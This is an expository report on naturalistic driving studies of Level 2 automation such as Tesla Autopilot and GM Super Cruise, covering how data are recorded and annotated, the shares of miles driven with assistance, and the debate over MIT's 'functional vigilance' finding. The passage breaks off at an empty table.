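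Three or four webcams film the driver's face, the driver's body, the road ahead and, in some cars, the instrument panel, at 30 frames per second. Each camera compresses its own video because the onboard computer is too weak to compress several streams at once. A GPS receiver records the car's position to within about five metres, and a motion sensor records acceleration and rotation. The car sends MIT only a brief status report over a mobile link, and staff visit to replace its storage drive when it is full.

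Each device produces data at its own rate. RIDER's solution is to stamp every video frame and every network message with the time from one shared clock. Afterwards, software lines the streams up in three steps:

1. It trims the videos to the period when all the cameras were running.
2. It puts them on a common grid of 30 frames per second, repeating frames where a camera slowed to 15 in poor light.
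3. It gives each frame the vehicle readings whose time stamps are closest.

If a car sends its speed ten times a second, the reading attached to a video frame was taken within about 0.05 seconds of that frame, compared with timing errors of up to two seconds in UDRIVE's cars.

MIT also discards trips that it cannot repair or use, including trips shorter than 30 seconds, trips in which the car never moved, and trips in which one device stopped at least a minute before the others.

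### Reading whether the system is on

No sensor directly measures whether Autopilot is engaged. The information is usually in the car's network messages, but each message consists of an identifying number and a few bytes of data, and manufacturers publish little about what these mean. To find it, researchers can switch the system on and off repeatedly and look for a value that changes each time. RIDER saves all the raw messages, including those nobody can interpret yet, so a researcher who later decodes one can also read it in recordings of old trips.

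The camera on the instrument panel records information that researchers cannot get from the car's network. They can train software to recognise the icon that appears when the system is on. On some displays, however, the same icon is grey when the system is available and coloured when it is engaged, and sunlight can make the two hard to distinguish. Mistaking "available" for "engaged" would inflate the share of miles attributed to the system. A software update can also change the icon or the messages, so researchers have to recheck their methods after each one.

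With this signal, researchers can calculate how long and how far a car travelled with the system on, and find the video from just before it disengaged. Suppose the system is on from frame 18,000 to frame 36,000 of a trip recorded at 30 frames per second. That is 600 seconds, and at an average of 60 mph the car covers ten miles. The last 300 of those frames show where the driver was looking in the ten seconds before the system disengaged.

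People first label a sample of face images by hand according to where the driver is looking, for example "road", "left" or "instrument panel". A neural network trained on these examples then labels the remaining frames. MIT applies similar methods to the driver's posture and the road scene.

### Sampled epochs or whole trips

Fridman and colleagues argue that sampled epochs are no longer enough to understand how people drive with automation. Epochs leave almost all of the recordings unexamined, but the important questions about assistance concern entire trips: when drivers switch the system on, how long they leave it on, and what they do while it is on. Researchers may not know which moments are worth studying until they have processed all the recordings.

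Annotating every recording by hand would be impractical. In 2019 MIT had 2.2 billion frames of drivers' faces, or about 20,000 hours of video. At Virginia Tech, new annotators could work no more than four hours a day because the task is tiring. At four hours a day, one person labelling MIT's video as fast as it played would need about 20 years, and marking each glance takes longer than playing the video. UDRIVE's researchers annotated car drivers' non-driving activities in about 167 hours of trips, less than half a percent of their car recordings.

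Labelling a sample of video frames is often enough. If drivers look away from the road 10 percent of the time, checking 1,000 random moments spread over many trips will usually give an estimate within about two percentage points. Processing every frame removes this error, but MIT would still have only 122 drivers, and differences between people are a much larger source of uncertainty. For simple averages, recruiting more drivers therefore improves the estimate more than labelling more frames does.

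Samples fail when the behaviour is rare or unfolds over time. Suppose that once in every 1,000 hours a driver dozes off for 40 seconds with the system on, and the car neither brakes nor swerves. MIT's 20,000 hours would contain about 20 such episodes. An acceleration trigger would flag none of them, and 20,000 random 15-second epochs would most likely miss them all. A 15-second epoch also cannot show by itself whether a driver became less attentive over the previous half hour.

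Software that searches whole trips could find these episodes, but it would also flag many drivers who were only squinting or looking down, and people would have to check the flags. The 100-Car study had the same problem with its 110,000 flagged moments, although its software looked for hard braking rather than facial images. Fridman and colleagues accept that manual annotation and expert review are still valuable. Virginia Tech continued to sample epochs in its later work on partial automation, while MIT used its longer recordings to study how attentive Autopilot drivers are.

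### How far to trust the labels

Annotators disagree, especially about matters of judgement. Dingus and colleagues tested 14 annotators, who had to decide whether flagged moments were real events, and found that they agreed with experts 88.4 percent of the time on average. On the first test, three agreed with the experts on every moment, while one agreed on 65 percent.

Percentages like these can flatter the annotators, because people who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

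**kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)**

Two annotators who each label 90 percent of clips "eyes on road" would agree on 82 percent by chance alone. If they actually agree on 90 percent, kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Kappa in the 100-Car study was 0.65. Dingus and colleagues call this somewhat low but attribute it partly to the subjective task and the number of annotators.

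SHRP 2 had stricter checks. Annotators had to score 90 percent on a test before they could start, and a second person reviewed every crash and near-crash. The share of baselines reviewed fell to 50 percent for accurate annotators, and sometimes to 25 percent. Reviewing finished work catches mistakes but does not show whether two people would independently reach the same answer. To measure that agreement, Virginia Tech regularly tested its annotators, who matched the experts on 88 percent of answers for crashes and near-crashes and 92 percent for baselines.

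These averages combine easy questions with difficult ones. Almost anyone can see whether an airbag went off, but annotators who rated traffic density on a seven-level scale matched the experts on only 63 percent of crashes and near-crashes. This rose to 92 percent when Hankey and colleagues allowed answers that were one level off. They advise other researchers to merge the levels into two or three. Traffic density is among the data researchers most need when they compare assisted with manual driving.

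Software doesn't tire as human annotators do, but it can repeat the same error thousands of times, for example whenever a driver wears sunglasses. Software that relies on head position will also miss many glances when drivers move only their eyes to look at a screen. Fridman and colleagues give no error rates for their gaze labels in their description of the study, so readers have to look for them in each later analysis.

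Even a small error rate can distort the result. Suppose software labels 95 percent of frames correctly, whether the driver is looking at the road or away, and she really looks away 10 percent of the time. It will catch 9.5 of those 10 points but will also mislabel 5 percent of the remaining 90, which adds 4.5. The measured figure is 14 percent. Researchers who know the error rates from a hand-labelled sample can correct for them:

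**true share = (measured share − false alarm rate) ÷ (1 − false alarm rate − miss rate)**

Here that is (0.14 − 0.05) ÷ 0.90, which gives 10 percent again. The correction only works if the error rates are the same in the sample as in the data. If the software makes more errors at night, and people use assistance mostly by day, the corrected figures could show a difference between assisted and manual driving that does not exist.

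Errors in glance length are harder to correct. A three-second glance lasts 90 frames. If 5 percent of frames were mislabelled at random, the chance of labelling the whole glance without a break would be only about 1 percent, and one long, dangerous glance would look like several short ones. Researchers can smooth the labels by ignoring very brief changes, but this also removes some real glances.

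### Who agreed to the filming, and who can see it

SHRP 2 could include only people who had signed a consent form, but others sometimes drove the participants' cars, so staff reviewed nearly 6.5 million trip files to identify the driver. About 10.5 percent showed someone who had probably not consented. All but nine of the 3,358 vehicles had at least one such trip. The National Academies advised the programme to adopt a consistent policy for this data and to warn participants strongly against driving across borders or into other places that do not allow cameras.

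In MIT's study, labels on the car windows warn passengers and other drivers about the recording. Passengers do not sign anything, although the cameras can also record sound. MIT removes trips by drivers who have not consented, and participants can ask it to delete particular trips or dates.

Because the recordings show faces and the way to people's homes, researchers cannot simply publish them. SHRP 2 set up a website with summaries, annotations and video of the road ahead for each crash and near-crash, but without personal details. More than 1,000 researchers had registered by 2016. The US government set aside $4 million a year for four years to keep the data available, according to Bärgman and colleagues. UDRIVE had a budget of €10.7 million, three-quarters of it from the European Commission, but no outside money for access after the project ended. A few partners kept the data at their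 own expense, and other researchers had to arrange to work with them.

A consortium of carmakers, suppliers, insurers and other organisations has funded more than a decade of MIT's recording, which few public grants would do. It had more than 25 members by 2025. Full members can use the data internally. Toyota, a founding member, uses it to study how people drive with lane centring and adaptive cruise control, according to MIT (2025). Companies with a commercial interest in the results can therefore examine the recordings, while most independent researchers cannot check the labels or repeat an analysis. MIT says the consortium has "published select outcomes".

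The public has received very little of the video. One release contained 20,100 frames from the consortium's recordings, according to MIT News, or about three for every million frames the study had in 2019. Its labels mark objects in the road scene, so it is useful for training software to recognise them but not for studying whether drivers were watching the road. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI) paid for its own dataset on Level 2 systems, which it describes as available for a wide range of research questions.

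## Counting the miles driven with partial automation, 2016 to 2023

Between September 2016 and December 2017, Virginia Tech lent each of 120 motorway commuters around Washington a car that could steer and control its speed at the same time. *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* (Russell, Blanco and colleagues, 2018) reports how far they drove with each function on and what they did while using it. This was the first NHTSA-sponsored study of how people use such cars in everyday driving.

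### Five makes and three kinds of epoch

The researchers leased two each of the Audi Q7, Infiniti Q50, Mercedes-Benz E350, Tesla Model S and Volvo XC90. Each car went to 12 people in turn, and each person kept it for four weeks. Half the participants were aged 25 to 39 and half 40 to 54, with equal numbers of men and women. Before handing over a car, a researcher explained the systems, demonstrated them on the road and watched the participant try them.

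All five models could combine adaptive cruise control with assisted steering. Some steered continuously, while others only corrected course as they approached a lane marking. Assisted steering became available at 20 mph in the Tesla and at between 37 and 45 mph in the other models. All the makers intended drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and to use assisted steering only on motorways in clear weather.

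An extra camera filmed the instrument panel, and software used its images and the car's network messages to work out which functions were on. The mileage figures come from the complete recordings. To study behaviour, annotators watched 15-second epochs. The researchers sampled these separately from three kinds of driving: 1,295 with both functions on, 1,083 with one on, and 1,052 with neither on even though the car was going faster than 40 mph on a road with visible markings. They took up to 12 epochs of each kind per driver, spread over the four weeks.

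The sample is stratified, so someone who used the system for 100 miles could contribute as many epochs as someone who used it for 1,500. This helps when comparing behaviour with the system on and off, but the epochs can't be used to measure how much people used it. Both functions were on in 38 percent of the epochs only because the researchers selected the sample that way.

### Three shares from the same recordings

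The participants drove 216,585 miles, of which 163,226 were above 40 mph. Above that speed, they had both functions on for 70,384 miles, one for 50,454 and neither for 42,388.

| Miles in the numerator | Miles in the denominator | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both functions on: 70,384 | All driving: 216,585 | 32.5% |
| Both functions on: 70,384 | Above 40 mph: 163,226 | 43.1% |
| At least one on: 120,838 | Above 40 mph: 163,226 | 74.0% |

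The 74 percent figure is the easiest to misread because it combines miles with cruise control alone and miles with steering assistance alone. In the Audi and the Volvo, steering assistance could come on automatically, so on some of these miles the driver may have handed over hardly any driving, working the pedals as usual while the car occasionally corrected the steering.

The 32.5 percent is probably slightly too low. Russell and colleagues count all driving below 40 mph as having no functions on, but the Tesla's steering worked at those speeds and four of the five models had separate features for slow traffic. The 43.1 percent is below the share of miles on which drivers could have used both functions, because nobody checked the lane markings along all 163,226 miles and the Infiniti's steering did not engage until 45 mph.

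All three figures are pooled shares, so they do not show what the average driver did. If one person drove 2,100 miles above 40 mph and another drove 620, the pooled share would be 43 percent whether they used both functions for 50 and 20 percent of those miles, respectively, or for 35 and 71 percent. The average of the two drivers' shares would be 35 percent in the first case and 53 percent in the second. Russell and colleagues also combine the five models, so their total could include heavy use in a Tesla and light use in an Infiniti.

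### How recruitment and pay affected the share

The participants averaged 1,805 miles in four weeks, or about 23,500 miles a year. They received 25 cents a mile up to 1,200 miles, or a flat $440 in total if they drove more, so passing 1,200 miles was worth an extra $140. Nobody was paid to use the assistance, but the long commutes, mileage payments and free toll lanes probably raised its use, especially as a share of all miles. Using only miles above 40 mph as the denominator removes some of this effect, but not the advantage of clear toll lanes.

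Borrowing the car could have raised or lowered the share. Participants had just seen a demonstration and, like some of the Michigan drivers, may have used the system as much as they could while they had the car. But only 29 percent had ever driven a car with any kind of assisted steering, and the researchers never gave people a make they already owned. Owners who had paid for the system and knew how it behaved might have used it more. The age limit probably lowered the share a little, since the oldest drivers in the Michigan test had used adaptive cruise control the most and nobody in this study was over 54.

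A smaller experiment by the same researchers shows how much the road and the instructions can affect the share of miles driven with assistance. They asked 48 other people to drive a Tesla Model S from Blacksburg, Virginia, to a charging station 125 miles away in Bristol, Tennessee, and back. Almost the whole route was motorway. The researchers cancelled drives if they expected heavy rain or snow, and they told participants to use the assistance whenever they felt comfortable. Participants had both functions on for 9,143 of 10,401 miles, or 88 percent.

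### Roads, traffic and rain

Russell and colleagues compared conditions across the three kinds of epoch to find out when people in the four-week study used the assistance. They reported the results as odds ratios for having more of the functions on.

| Condition | Compared with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Interstate with controlled access | Business or industrial road | 2.14 |
| Traffic that restricts manoeuvring | Free or stable traffic | 0.82 |
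| Rain | Clear weather | 0.53 |
| One-way traffic | Two-way traffic | 0.25 |

An odds ratio of 0.53 means that a driver who would have the assistance on in half of comparable dry moments would have it on in about 35 percent of rainy ones. The researchers do not explain the one-way result, which is the largest, but slip roads may account for it.

Drivers also used the functions more on longer trips. At least one function was on in 85 percent of epochs from the longest trips, which averaged 2 hours 40 minutes, and in 71 percent of epochs from the shortest, which averaged 33 minutes.

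These choices broadly match what the makers advised and what the researchers had taught. But drivers broke at least one of the makers' conditions in 247 (19 percent) of the 1,295 epochs with both functions on. The driver was on an unsuitable road in 140 epochs, it was raining in 81, and the driver had both hands off the wheel in 45, with some epochs breaking two conditions. No epoch showed a driver tricking the system, for example by hanging a weight on the wheel.

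Later data from customers' own cars show a similar pattern. In *Field Study of the Level 2 Super Cruise Using Telematics Data*, LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues studied the General Motors (GM) system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped roads. Drivers were less likely to switch on Super Cruise in rain, in cities and by day, but traffic had a much larger effect than any of these. Uses of the system in which traffic flowed freely throughout accounted for 73 percent of the driving with Super Cruise engaged.

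### What the Virginia Tech drivers did meanwhile

Annotators saw drivers doing something besides driving in about 60 percent of epochs with both functions on, 62 percent with one on and 66 percent with neither. Talking to a passenger was the most common activity. After adjusting for road, traffic, weather, driver and car, the researchers estimated fewer distractions with the assistance on, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.0506).

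These percentages are high partly because the epochs are long. SHRP 2 annotators found such activities in 52 percent of ordinary driving, but they looked at only six seconds at a time. When Russell and colleagues shortened their epochs to six seconds, their overall figure fell from 62 to 53 percent.

The same activity may take more of a driver's attention when the car is steering, so the researchers also measured glances. Drivers engaged in another activity looked off the road 13.2 percent of the time with both functions on and 11.7 percent with neither. This difference was not significant either, so it could be chance or a real effect too small for this sample to detect. Noble, Miles and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating driver eye glance behavior and secondary task engagement*, did find that drivers looked away for longer with automation on than with it available but off.

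Russell and colleagues treat attention to the instrument panel as a sign of supervision, because the panel shows whether the assistance is working. This interpretation is generous, since their "instrument panel" category also includes the centre screen, and annotators often couldn't tell whether a driver was checking the system or changing the radio station.

### Responses to 449 requests

When the steering assistance needed the driver to act, the car issued a request to intervene with a sound and a visual signal. Four models did this when they did not detect hands on the wheel, and the Infiniti did it when it was leaving its lane. The researchers analysed 449 requests, fewer than four per driver. In 331 of them, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel, which probably explains why many participants called the requests confusing or annoying.

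That leaves 118 requests to drivers with no hands on the wheel.

| Response within five seconds | Requests | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Any reaction, such as a glance at the panel | 95 of 118 | 0.94 seconds |
| A hand back on the wheel | 83 of 118 | 1.79 seconds |

The researchers conclude that drivers were receptive to the requests, but each average leaves out the people who did not respond in time. Counting the 35 requests where the driver did not put a hand on the wheel as five seconds each raises the average from 1.8 to 2.7 seconds, and the true figure could be higher. Some of those requests may have ended on their own.

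Russell and colleagues describe six of these 35 cases individually. All six drivers were looking ahead in clear weather and light or steady traffic, and four kept their hands hovering near the wheel. The researchers infer that the drivers were testing how long the car would let them go, and some were showing it off to a passenger. This explanation is convincing for those six cases, but it does not account for the other 29.

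Three of the models displayed a silent visual prompt before the full request, and drivers ignored 108 of the 129 prompts in the sample. These figures do not measure how often prompts work, because the researchers looked only at prompts that were followed by a request. If a driver noticed a prompt and put her hands back on the wheel, there was no request, and the prompt was not included in the sample.

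### Seventy-one safety-critical events

The recordings contained five crashes and 66 near-crashes. Three of the crashes were kerb strikes and a fourth happened while parking. In the fifth, a driver who had been using both functions entered a toll lane reserved for buses and hit the gate at low speed. The driver had braked before hitting the gate, which overrode the assistance. Nobody was hurt.

| Driving | Events | Miles | Events per 1,000 miles |
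|---|---|---|---|
| Both functions on | 13 | 70,340 | 0.18 |
| One function on | 11 | 50,454 | 0.22 |
| Neither, above 40 mph | 7 | 42,431 | 0.16 |
| Neither, below 40 mph | 40 | 53,360 | 0.75 |

(Two of these mileages differ by about 40 miles from those the researchers give elsewhere, which does not affect the results.) Above 40 mph, event rates are almost the same with both functions on as with neither. Comparing driving with both functions on against all driving with neither makes the assistance seem to reduce events by 62 percent, but that difference comes from driving on town streets and in car parks. The comparison makes the same kind of error as the hypothetical hard-braking example.

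Russell and colleagues found no statistical relationship between assistance and the rate of events, but with 13 events against seven, they could have detected only a very large one. A simple calculation that treats the events as independent suggests that the rate with both functions on could be anywhere from less than half to almost three times the rate with neither on.

Of the 12 near-crashes with both functions on, nine involved hard braking for a vehicle ahead and three involved a vehicle merging or drifting into the lane. The researchers note that the car might have resolved these conflicts if the driver had waited, but the video cannot show whether it would have. No request to intervene accompanied any of the 71 events. This is little evidence of the quality of the warnings, because only the steering assistance issued requests and most of the conflicts involved braking.

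Counts of safety-critical events that occurred with automation on are almost impossible to interpret without the share of miles driven with it on. *Real-World Use of Automated Driving Systems and Their Consequences* (2020) covers 50 people who drove their own partially automated cars for a year. Automation was in use in 47 of their 235 safety-critical events, or 20 percent. If they used automation for 20 percent of comparable miles, the event rate was the same with it on or off, but if they used it for 40 percent, the rate was much lower with it on.

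### Shares in other cars

In 2018, MIT researchers presented early results from 22 Teslas whose owners had volunteered. Autopilot was on for 36 percent of all miles, according to *Tesla Autopilot Most Often Used For Highway-Speed Driving, MIT Researchers Say* (della Cava, 2018). MIT later published a figure of 34.8 percent.

Reagan, Hu and colleagues counted miles separately by type of road for MIT's borrowed cars in *Measuring adult drivers' use of Level 1 and 2 driving automation* (2019). The Range Rover Evoque had only adaptive cruise control, while the Volvo S90 also had Pilot Assist, which adds lane centring. Volvo improved the lane centring with a software update during the study. Pilot Assist was on for 11 percent of freeway miles before the update and 20 percent afterwards, according to *Is automation used where it's intended?* (2019) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety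 (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund.

Better steering probably encouraged people to use the system more, but different people drove the car before and after the update. Use of cruise control alone fell from 11 to 8 percent of freeway miles, so total assisted driving rose only from 22 to 28 percent. Some of the increase in the system's use may have come from drivers who would otherwise have used cruise control alone.

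The largest sample is LeBlanc and colleagues' 2,642 Cadillac CT6 saloons, which sent data to GM for 14 months from February 2020. The researchers, from the University of Michigan and GM, had no video and did not know who was driving. The cars covered 24 million miles, about 1.7 million of them with Super Cruise engaged. (The paper's statement that the median car travelled 8,178 miles with Super Cruise engaged must refer to total mileage, since 1.7 million miles is only about 650 per car.)

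A University of Utah project studied 30 people who had never used Level 2 automation. *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* reports that they drove for six to eight weeks, commuted on the interstate for at least 20 minutes each way, and were told to use the automation as often as they felt comfortable. They had it on more than 70 percent of the time, according to a summary of *A multi-method approach to understanding drivers' experiences and behavior*.

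| Study | System | Sample | Denominator | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | Five makes | 120 borrowers | All miles | 32.5% |
| Russell and colleagues | Five makes | 120 borrowers | Miles above 40 mph | 43.1% |
| della Cava | Tesla Autopilot | 22 owners' cars | All miles | 36% |
| IIHS | Volvo Pilot Assist, updated | Borrowers, four weeks | Freeway miles | 20% |
| IIHS | Evoque, cruise control only | Borrowers, four weeks | Freeway miles | 40% |
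| LeBlanc and colleagues | GM Super Cruise | 2,642 customers' cars | All miles | 7% |
| LeBlanc and colleagues | GM Super Cruise | 2,642 customers' cars | Motorway miles | 18% |
| LeBlanc and colleagues | GM Super Cruise | 2,642 customers' cars | Miles when conditions were met | 45% |
| *A multi-method approach* | Level 2 | 30 newcomers, told to use it | Time | Over 70% |

The Super Cruise rows differ by a factor of six, although the cars and the engaged miles are the same. Even the 45 percent depends partly on drivers' choices, because one of the conditions was that the driver had enabled adaptive cruise control. Its similarity to Virginia Tech's 43.1 percent is a coincidence, since Virginia Tech's denominator includes fast roads of every kind.

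The closest match in the table is between Pilot Assist and Super Cruise, which were used for 20 and 18 percent of motorway driving. One figure comes from borrowers and the other from customers, and neither group was told to use the system as much as possible. The similar figures suggest that ordinary drivers with these early systems did most of their motorway driving without them. However, the Super Cruise data come from the first year of the pandemic, when emptier roads would have made the system easier to use but people commuted less.

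The Tesla owners used Autopilot far more than the Cadillac owners used Super Cruise. Autopilot worked on more roads, and MIT's volunteers were probably enthusiasts. Super Cruise at first worked only on about 130,000 miles of mapped motorway. Drivers never turned it on in 28 percent of the cars where they could have. Of the cars where they did, 54 percent had it on for more than a tenth of their motorway miles and 14 percent for more than half.

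### When assistance adds miles

None of these shares shows whether people drive more in total, which they may do because the car makes driving less tiring. In a survey of Californians with partially automated electric cars, 36 percent of 628 Autopilot users said they made more long-distance trips because of it. *A Quantitative Investigation into the Impact of Partially Automated Vehicles* estimates that Autopilot adds an average of 4,884 miles a year per driver.

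The researchers used propensity score matching, which compares each user with a non-user whose recorded characteristics made them about equally likely to have the system. This removes differences recorded in the survey, such as income, but not others. For example, someone who expects to drive to another state every month has a good reason to buy Autopilot, and would have driven those miles anyway. The mileage also comes from people's own estimates, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

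Suppose a driver covers 12,000 miles a year with a driver-assistance system on for 30 percent of them. She then adds 4,884 miles of long trips, with the system on for 90 percent of those miles. The system's share of her total mileage rises to 47 percent, even though she uses it no more on her original miles and drives about 500 more miles by hand than before.

A four-week loan without a baseline cannot show whether driver assistance leads people to drive more. In the Virginia Tech study, any extra trips that participants made because they enjoyed the assistance would look the same as trips they made for the mileage payment. To measure induced driving, researchers would need to record the same people's mileage for months before and after they got the system, along with the mileage of similar people who did not get it.

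### Systems that work on city streets

No independent study using instrumented cars appears to have measured the share of miles driven with newer Level 2 systems that also work on city streets, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Tesla publishes mileage totals, including nearly 2 billion miles in 2025 according to its *Article 39*, but calculating a share also requires the miles the same cars were driven manually. The public summary of VTTI's Level 2 dataset doesn't give a share either.

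The other available figures are self-reported. In interviews for *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), several of 17 Full Self-Driving users put their use at 90 percent or more, and one put it between 25 and 49 percent. The researchers chose this system partly because its owners are active and well organised, so these users are unlikely to be typical. Figures for the share of trips, such as the one in TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026), are harder still to compare, because a trip can count as assisted even if the driver does half of it by hand.

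These reports make it plausible that some people now hand over far more of their driving than anyone in the motorway studies could. Researchers who measure this will find it easier to choose a denominator, because when a system works on almost every road and at almost every speed, the total miles driven and the miles where the system is available are nearly the same.

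## The dispute over whether Autopilot drivers stay alert, 2018 to 2021

MIT's figure of 34.8 percent for Autopilot's share of miles comes from *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (Fridman and colleagues, 2019), which concluded that drivers were still ready to take over while the car steered. In 2021, other MIT researchers reported that drivers looked away from the road for longer with Autopilot on. The 2021 study used recordings from the same project, according to the electric-car news site Electrek.

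The 2019 result was the more surprising of the two because it seemed to contradict the half-hour limit on visual attention that Bainbridge cited. According to Scientific American, research on the problem dates to 1948, when the psychologist Mackworth had British radar operators watch a rigged clock for errors. In more recent versions, people became less accurate after 15 minutes.

### 18,928 disengagements

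The 2019 paper covers 323,384 miles driven in 21 Teslas, about 112,500 of them with Autopilot on. Annotators examined 18,928 disengagements, roughly one for every six Autopilot miles. They judged that fewer than half involved a "tricky situation", meaning a challenging scenario that could in theory have led to a crash.

For each tricky situation, several annotators then judged when the driver responded relative to the "critical signal", the cue that something needed attention. They continued until they agreed. A response was late if it took more than one second, according to Business Insider.

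Published accounts differ on the number of tricky situations. The paper's abstract and Business Insider give 8,729, while *MIT Study*, a summary by a reader named Rei on the technology site Slashdot, gives 8,682 and breaks down the responses. The abstract's figure is better because it comes from the researchers, though the difference of 47 cases barely affects the percentages.

| Driver's response | Share | Approximate number out of 8,729 |
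|---|---|---|
| Anticipated the situation and prevented it | 90.6% | 7,910 |
| Responded rapidly or in time | 4.5% | 390 |
| Responded slowly or missed it | 0% | 0 |
| Other | 4.9% | 430 |

In nine cases out of ten, the driver acted before the trouble developed, which shows foresight rather than quick reactions. Only about 390 cases clearly show a driver reacting in time to trouble that had already begun. The researchers judged the driver "functionally vigilant" in all 8,729 cases, including the 430 or so classed as "other".

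Functional vigilance covers a driver's ability to detect critical signals and to choose when and where to drive by hand, so it is broader than watching the road. A driver who glanced at messages on an empty stretch of motorway but took over before the roadworks could still count as functionally vigilant.

The researchers suggest that drivers stayed alert because they knew Autopilot was imperfect and also used it in situations it was not designed for. This is plausible, since a tricky situation arose about every 13 Autopilot miles, or every 13 minutes at 60 mph, which frequently reminded drivers of the system's limits. A commenter on Rei's summary who claimed to be a participant said that Autopilot handled the crests of hills poorly and that this accounted for many of the disengagements.

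If this explanation is right, the result may not hold for better systems. Rei reports that fewer than a quarter of the cars had second-generation Autopilot hardware, when Tesla was already introducing the third, and that most of the miles were driven on older software. Drivers of newer versions would get fewer reminders, the problem Bainbridge described in industrial plants.

### What zero late responses can prove

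Another commenter on Slashdot did not believe a rate of exactly zero and asked for confidence intervals. They are easy to calculate. If each response has a probability *p* of being late, the chance of seeing no late responses in *n* independent situations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with the data is the one that makes this chance 5 percent. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the solution is close to a simple fraction, which statisticians call the rule of three:

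**upper 95% limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of trials without a failure**

The limit depends heavily on what counts as a trial.

| Trials | Number | Upper limit on late responses |
|---|---|---|
| All tricky situations | 8,729 | 1 in 2,900 situations |
| Situations the driver had not prevented | About 390 | 1 in 130 situations |
| Autopilot miles | About 112,500 | 1 in 37,500 miles |
| Cars | 21 | 13% of drivers |

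The second row is the fairer test of reactions, and its limit is more than 20 times higher than the first row's. The third row's limit, one late response every 37,500 miles, would still allow many late responses across a whole fleet. In *Elon Musk*, a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Tesla's chief executive said that about 400,000 of its cars had the full set of sensors. If each drove 10,000 miles a year with Autopilot on for 34.8 percent of them, that rate would produce about 37,000 late responses a year. The true number could be far lower, but the MIT recordings cannot rule out one this high.

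The first three rows also assume that the trials are independent, and they were not. On average, each car contributed more than 400 tricky situations. If a few people habitually respond late and everyone else responds in time, the number of drivers matters much more than the number of situations. The paper counts cars, and some had more than one regular driver, since della Cava lists 34 owners for the 22 cars in the project's earlier results. Treating each car as one driver gives the last row. Even if 13 percent of such drivers were habitually late, a random sample of 21 would still have a 5 percent chance of including none of them. (The rule of three is slightly too high for small samples and would give 14 percent.)

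The annotators would also have had to recognise every late response. They could see that the driver had taken over and that no crash followed, which may have made a slow response look adequate. Because they worked towards agreement, there is no measure of disagreement in their final labels comparable to the 100-Car study's kappa.

The researchers did not apply the same test to manual driving, so nobody can tell whether these drivers were more or less alert with Autopilot on. The data also included no crashes, but American drivers have a police-reported crash only about once every half a million miles, so most groups of drivers would cover 112,500 miles without one, with or without Autopilot.

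### Hazards that drivers missed

The study's biggest weakness is that every case in its sample begins with a disengagement, and more data of the same kind would not fix this. Many disengagements happen because the driver has noticed something and acted. If the driver fails to notice a hazard and it passes, Autopilot stays on and annotators never see the clip. Business Insider lists this among the researchers' own caveats.

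Suppose a driver meets 1,000 hazards with Autopilot on. She notices 990 of them in time and takes over. Of the ten she misses, nine clear by themselves, for example because the stopped car ahead moves off, and she brakes at the last moment for the tenth. A sample of disengagements would contain 991 cases, one of them a late response. That gives a failure rate of 0.1 percent, although she failed to notice 1 percent of the hazards in time.

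As the example shows, such a sample can still contain some failures. The MIT researchers also included disengagements that Autopilot initiated, which could have happened while a driver was looking elsewhere. The lack of late responses in these cases is therefore some evidence that the drivers were alert, but it is much weaker evidence than 8,729 successes out of 8,729 suggests.

Crash investigations cover what this kind of sample leaves out. According to NHTSA, the driver of a Tesla that hit a lorry while on Autopilot in 2016 should have been able to see the lorry for at least seven seconds before the crash. The regulator later reviewed 956 reported crashes and set aside 489 for reasons such as insufficient data or another vehicle being at fault. It classed 211 of the other 467 as frontal collisions that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or make less severe. Fourteen people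 died in those 211 collisions.

In 109 crashes, NHTSA's investigators could estimate how long the hazard had been visible. It had been visible for five seconds or more in 59 of them and for over ten seconds in 19, far longer than the one second that counted as late at MIT. NHTSA concluded that before a 2023 recall, Autopilot's design had not done enough to keep drivers engaged.

This proves that some Autopilot drivers missed obvious hazards for a long time, but not how often this happened, because investigators who start from crashes do not see all the similar hazards that drivers handled. The MIT researchers had the opposite problem, and combining the two sources does not produce a rate either.

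### The volunteers and the public argument

The most detailed criticism came from the journalist Edward Niedermeyer, in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*. He objected that MIT had recruited participants through channels such as online forums, which attract many Tesla enthusiasts, some of whom own shares in the company. Such people might drive more carefully in a study that could vindicate Autopilot.

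The article's objection that MIT screened and trained participants probably doesn't apply to the Autopilot result. MIT did this only with drivers who borrowed cars, and the Teslas appear to have belonged to their drivers.

The self-described participant on Slashdot had answered a flyer at a Tesla service centre and had been driving with the cameras since September 2016. This person reported remembering the cameras, and paying extra attention, perhaps 1 percent of the time. That is one anonymous account, but it would be hard to act more attentive for the cameras on every commute for more than a year. Participants' enthusiasm is a more serious source of bias, because people who follow Autopilot's development closely probably also know more about its faults.

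The Drive acknowledged that the researchers had raised many limitations themselves. Their participants were technically minded and included no high-risk groups such as teenagers. Vigilance might decline over periods longer than they had studied, and it was uncertain how functional vigilance related to safety. Niedermeyer's main complaint about the publicity was that Musk had quoted the paper on Twitter without these caveats. Niedermeyer also disclosed that Fridman had blocked him on Twitter, and that this and other signs of what he saw as pro-Tesla bias had affected his view of the work. Fridman said that Tesla had never funded his research and that he had never owned its cars or shares.

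In an interview with Musk, Fridman called the sample "just a small subset" and asked whether the result would hold for other drivers. Musk replied that the question would soon be moot because, by the following year at the latest, human intervention would make the cars less safe. Six years later, Tesla's most advanced system still had "Supervised" in its name. Fridman disagreed with Musk about the value of cameras that monitor the driver, which he expected to be useful in both the short and the long term.

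### Measuring glances

Researchers can measure where drivers look without first deciding which situations are dangerous. They divide the video into glances, each lasting from when the eyes reach one area until they leave it for another. For example, in 30 seconds a driver might look at the road for 8 seconds, then the centre screen for 1, the road for 6, a mirror for 0.5, the road for 4.5, the screen for 2.5, and the road for 7.5.

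| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
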